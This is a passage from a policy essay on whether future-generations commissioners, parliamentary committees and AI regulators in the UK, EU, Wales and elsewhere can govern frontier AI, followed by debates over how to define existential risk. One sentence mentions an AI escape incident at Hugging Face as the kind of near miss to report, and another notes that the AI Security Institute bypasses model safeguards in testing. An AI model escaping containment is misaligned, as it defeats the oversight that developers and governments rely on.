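Reynolds objects that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain them and might cost Britain access to their models. The concern about access is reasonable, because companies and hospitals need the best models to find weaknesses in their own software. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld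 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but the UK had no law on frontier models, so the EU's AI rules might explain only the difference of four percentage points, or less.

In October 2026 the government itself moved towards limited powers by proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn from cyber incidents involving AI, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith thinks it would go much further and let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. On Smith's reading, a developer could come under the law because a power company used its model. The government is also considering how companies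 should report near misses, which could include an escape like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt.

Reformers disagree about what the institute should become. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making it an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers and without regulatory powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to become a regulator that can enforce safety standards.

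Keeping the institute out of enforcement would protect its relationship with developers, who may tell a research partner things they would hide from a regulator. But it would leave nobody able to stop a dangerous release. In aviation, one of Metreweli's models for AI testing, Britain divides the work between a body that investigates accidents and another that licenses airlines. The institute could test models and publish its findings, while a regulator decided what to do about them. This would cost more, and the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists.

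Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also help British AI-testing companies grow. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. More testers would be useful, but an institute that promoted them would find it harder to say that their tests were inadequate.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to combine specific rules with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee identifies ten gaps, and the one that most clearly affects future generations is the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no later government can recall the copies. Parliament could require an independent test before such a release, with a stricter standard than for a model the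 company can still switch off. The institute already has people who could run the test.

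## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The UK's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if the developer gives it access. California can require developers to submit reports but has no laboratory to check them. Most future-generations institutions have neither a laboratory nor any power over developers.

| Body or proposal | Does its mandate cover AI? | Knowledge of AI | Strongest power | Independence | Speed |
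|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner (abolished) | Yes, under science and technology | Up to four staff for all subjects | Delay bills | Independent, but the Knesset could change the law | While a bill was under debate |
| Hungary's ombudsman (until 2011) | Environment only | Mostly lawyers | Enter sites, demand companies' papers | Strong, until the government removed it | When damage was imminent |
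| John and MacAskill's second chamber (proposed) | Yes | Perhaps some expert seats | Block laws | Members chosen by lot | Decades away |
| UK all-party group | If members chose it | Small general staff | None | Relied on donors | Inactive for most of two years |
| Lord Bird's commission (bill lapsed) | Emerging risks, AI not named | None required | Take public bodies to court | Seven-year terms, but a minister set the budget | Six-month wait before investigating |
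| *Future Proof*'s three lines (mostly not adopted) | Yes, as an extreme risk | Five specialists | Assign risks to ministers | Auditors outside government | Days |
| Welsh commissioner | Not named, but he took it up | Would need outside help | Make public bodies answer recommendations | Independent office | Main report every five years |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Yes, technology is a main task | Calls in experts | Propose resolutions | Sitting members of parliament | One main reply per term |
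| Policy Horizons Canada | Yes | Foresight staff | None | Part of the government | Occasional reports |
| UN envoy (vacant) | Broad enough | None yet | Advise and campaign | Chosen by the Secretary-General | No appointment by August 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes, except military uses | 40 experts | None | Members serve in a personal capacity | Yearly reports, extra briefs |
| EU commissioner for intergenerational fairness | Not specifically | Would need the AI Office's help | Influence the Commission's proposals | Part of the Commission | Progress report in 2028 |
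| EU AI Office | Yes, except military uses | Technical staff | Restrict or withdraw models, fine developers | Part of the Commission | Can act on a single model |
| New Zealand commissioner (proposed) | Yes, as an extreme risk | Not specified | Report to Parliament | Officer of Parliament | Would hear of many dangers from the news |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Strong | None in law | Part of the Cabinet Office | Often before release |
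| California's SB 53 | Yes | No laboratory | Compulsory reports, fines | State enforcement | Incident reports within 15 days |

None of the current bodies is both independent of the executive and able to give orders to AI developers. The EU's AI Office can withdraw a model, but it belongs to the Commission, which has proposed delaying some of its own AI rules. The Welsh commissioner can criticise ministers freely but has no authority over any developer. The two offices that combined independence with real powers, Hungary's ombudsman and Israel's commissioner, did not last in that form. Two cases are not many, but governments may tolerate a critic who can only publish, or a regulator they control, more readily than an independent office that can give orders.

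AI specialists mostly work in bodies that deal only with AI, partly because of budgets. A commissioner who has to cover rivers, wages and school meals will find it hard to justify giving a scarce post to someone who can evaluate a language model.

### Why these bodies have had so little influence on AI

Three explanations seem plausible: the founding laws leave out AI, the staff lack technical knowledge, or the institution has no power over private developers. All three conditions hold in Wales, so Wales alone cannot show which matters most. Other cases, where only some of the conditions hold, make it possible to tell their effects apart.

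The wording of an institution's founding law explains the least about its record on AI. Finland's committee has technology among its main tasks, yet no law or programme on AI clearly resulted from its work. The Welsh Act doesn't mention technology, but Walker took up AI. Israel's law did cover new technology, but the office closed too early to show whether that made a difference.

A broad mandate makes it easy to put off AI. In the foreword to the *Future Generations Report 2025*, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales lists priorities that include nature, carbon emissions, poverty, ill health, food and culture, but not AI. The law allowed him to add it, but he had many other subjects with a better claim on his staff's time.

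The laws and proposals are more likely to exclude security than AI. Israel's law, Lord Bird's Bill, the UN panel's mandate and the EU AI Act all exclude some military or national security matters. A body with a clear mandate for AI may therefore have no say over autonomous weapons, or over a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens.

The commissioners' lack of technical staff explains more. No commissioner for future generations has received a response on AI like the one Burnham gave to the AI Security Institute's letter, probably partly because the institute has experience testing models. But that expertise did not give the institute control over developers, which can still withhold a model from it or release one whose safeguards it has bypassed.

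The institute has technical skill but lacks independence, so the public saw its warning only because Burnham chose to release it. The UN panel's experts have more freedom to publish, but they are not allowed to recommend policies.

Lack of power over developers is the explanation that best fits the cases. The EU and the American states can require companies to act on frontier AI, while the advisory bodies depend on companies choosing to cooperate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal power, because the EU and the states wrote their laws specifically for AI. They also have unusual leverage, since developers want to sell in Europe and many are based in California. A Welsh or New Zealand commissioner with the same powers would achieve less. The AI Office has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well its powers work.

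Some of the failures were the fault of governments rather than developers. Finnish ministries could have acted on the committee's resolutions without anyone's permission, but some didn't know the resolutions existed. Canada's government could have written its AI strategy around the dangers its own foresight unit had described. In both countries the advisers lacked power over their own government, and a right to inspect AI companies would not have changed that.

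### Five-year reports and a fast-moving technology

Walker's office published its last five-yearly report in May 2025. The UN panel cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete. At that rate, the tasks would be seven to 27 times as long by December 2026 as when the report came out, and at least 100 times as long by May 2029. Nobody can safely extrapolate that far, but advice on AI from 2025 is unlikely to be much use by then.

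A longer planning horizon helps only if the forecasts are good, and AI forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, a year later, the date was 2047. An institution that had planned around the first forecast would have had to bring its plans forward by 13 years.

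In a session recorded in the Senedd's *Y Pwyllgor Cydraddoldeb a Chyfiawnder Cymdeithasol*, Walker said he wanted his five-yearly report to influence the parties' manifestos before the Welsh election, since future generations "won't have a vote in May". That is sensible for housing or preventive healthcare, where a government needs most of a term to change anything, but a manifesto promise about a particular AI model could be out of date by the election.

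Defenders of permanent institutions can reply that politicians forget about a danger unless somebody has the job of reminding them. In the UK, attention lapsed when the Lords committee on risk planning ended, and again when the all-party group lost its only organiser. Advocates describe the same difficulty when they try to interest politicians in existential risk. One told the legal scholar John Bliss that lawmakers reply that there are "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

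This is a good argument for a permanent body, but not for one that reports every five years. Walker asked for a pause on data centres 18 months after his main report, without waiting for the next one, and the UN panel also publishes between its annual reports. A standing body can therefore act quickly if its law lets it choose when to speak, but it cannot easily force a quick answer.

The reply is also less pressing for AI at the moment, because the subject is in the news almost every day. A permanent office would be more valuable after a few quiet years, when a government looking for savings might want to cut its testing staff, although it might close the office too.

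### One duty, several AI policies

In its annual report for 2025–26, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales introduces Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She thanks people in the 2020s for their difficult decisions and tells them, "Because you were bold, the air is clean." Ameerah is an effective way to make the future less abstract, but the office could just as easily have had her thank them for stopping a dangerous AI model, or complain that they delayed a treatment for an illness that runs in the family.

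A guardian could support any of three policies in Ameerah's name. Pausing frontier AI development might prevent extinction, speeding it up might cure diseases, and limiting data centres would help protect the climate. These policies conflict in Wales, which had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. Senedd Research reports that this was the most in Great Britain outside London, and the AI Growth Zone planned for south Wales could draw more than six times as much. A guardian who cared most about emissions might oppose the zone, one who expected AI to produce cures might welcome it, and one who feared extinction would want to know what the developers planned to train there.

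Counting future people settles less of this than one might expect. Take a five-year pause that delays a cure for a disease which kills a million people a year. Five million people die who could have lived, and nearly all of them are alive today. People born after the cure arrives lose little from the delay. Whether the pause was worth it depends mostly on how far it reduced the risk of extinction:

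| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Living people saved on average | Living people lost to the delay | Is the pause worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | about 8 million | 5 million | Yes, even if only living people count |
| 0.05 percentage points | about 4 million | 5 million | Only if future people count as well |
| None, because other countries carry on | 0 | 5 million | No |

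The numbers are invented, but they show that a duty to future generations changes the answer only in the second row. In the other rows, people disagree about the pause because they disagree about whether it would work, and a guardian has no special knowledge of that. The example leaves out the possibility that AI could make people safer, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic.

### Who decides what counts as an existential risk

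Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the usual definition of existential risk already favours some of these policies over others. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released in 2021), they object to defining the risk as a loss of humanity's "potential", because somebody has to decide what that potential is.

Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. That definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Many people would find it odd to put the two in the same category. Anyone who accepts the definition must treat a permanent halt to AI as a possible catastrophe, while someone who doesn't might see the halt as a way to avoid one.

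Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind this definition the techno-utopian approach. It combines three views: that people should explore ways of living beyond present human biology, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future often matter most. They argue that few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second view. They admit that nobody has properly surveyed the world's population, so their claim about ordinary people is a reasonable guess.

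They also apply the criticism to *Future Proof*. They complain that it followed Ord's book *The Precipice* in recommending research on making advanced AI safe, when it could have recommended delaying AI development, stopping it, or putting it under democratic control. This is largely accurate. But Ord and his colleagues could have left out a ban because it had little chance of acceptance in 2021, not because they shared a techno-utopian view of the future.

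Cremer and Kemp worry about powerful institutions as well as biased advice. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and hiding how they use them. Nuclear weapons are their best example. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a launch, and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control. If preventing extinction can justify almost anything, an office charged with preventing it could become dangerous too. This is a reason to be uneasy about the security exemptions in so many of the founding laws, because they remove outside scrutiny where a government is most likely to abuse AI.

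Cremer and Kemp propose separating two questions that the usual definition of existential risk combines. In their view, scientists can study how likely a catastrophe is, while the public should have a say in which futures are worth taking risks for. They want citizens' assemblies to approve policies before governments adopt them. Members would mainly speak as the people who have to live with the risk, whereas members of the citizens' assembly that John and MacAskill proposed would speak for people not yet born.

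Walker's consultation in Wales suggests that citizens may overlook little-known dangers. An assembly that spends months studying one subject with experts would probably do better, and Cremer and Kemp point out that people often become more concerned about a problem after deliberating about it. But an assembly takes time to recruit and inform, so it is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to judging whether a model due next month is safe.

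### How longtermists answer

Longtermists have answered some of these points in replies to another critic, the philosopher Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, avoid them. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* defends Bostrom himself, arguing that he was working out what utilitarianism implies without endorsing it. By this account, people can worry about extinction without wanting to fill the galaxy with as many happy beings as possible.

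Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined. He suggests that people first make the world safe from existential risk and then take as long as they need to decide together what future they want, a process he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order doesn't work because people can't know whether the world is safe until they have decided which outcomes to prevent, and they disagree about more than extinction. For example, one person may consider a slow-changing society safe while another considers it permanently stagnant.

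Cremer and Kemp agree with the other side that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. The dispute therefore matters less for a body whose mandate is to prevent mass death than for one that must protect humanity's "potential". But the narrower mandate would not cover a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over the paper, including over whether donors might stop funding them. This is one side's account, but it is a warning for any guardian that would depend on the same donors, as the UN envoy might if philanthropists funded the position.

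### Lawyers for people who do not exist yet

Some lawyers have tried to work for future generations without any official appointment. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 people involved in legal and political work on existential risk and spent five months observing the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that looks for ways the law could reduce such risks. Bliss broadly agrees with the group's aims and says his friendly relations with its members probably affected some of his interpretations.

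Lawyers normally take instructions from a client, but future people cannot give any. Some of the people Bliss studied therefore refused to say that they "represent" future generations. One suggested that they had to hold themselves accountable through the quality of their own moral reasoning. Another thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, who tend to ignore unlikely dangers and distant generations. Others worried that with such a remote client, they could justify whatever they already wanted to do. To guard against this, they reminded themselves that the $5,000 they might spend on an event could instead save a child's life.

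That is a demanding standard, but nobody outside the group can enforce it. Public guardians have the advantage of outside oversight. The Welsh commissioner cannot consult future people either, but auditors check his accounts, a parliamentary committee questions him every year, and the First Minister chooses his successor.

Bliss also found that the movement was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities, although its members came from many countries. Participants told him that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because they seemed to draw attention away from people suffering now. One member of the project ran an eleven-week course for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty and corruption around them, but in a survey at the end, the students rated people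 in the far future as the group deserving the most concern. The result suggests that the idea can appeal to people outside Oxford and California, but it is weak evidence of what the students would conclude by themselves, because an advocate taught the course and ran the survey.

The lawyers suggested two ways to act for people whose wishes they cannot know. One was to protect basic needs, such as survival and a minimum of well-being, which people will presumably have in any century. This rules out extinction, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the three AI policies, since a safe technology, a cure and a stable climate all meet basic needs.

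The other was to keep options open, as Israel's commissioner tried to do. This gives a guardian more guidance. A government can lift a pause, but it cannot recall a model that anyone could download. It can close a data centre more easily than it can replace the only supplier of software for its hospitals. But a government that keeps extending a pause also removes options, and a guardian cannot use the principle to decide how long sick people should wait for a cure.
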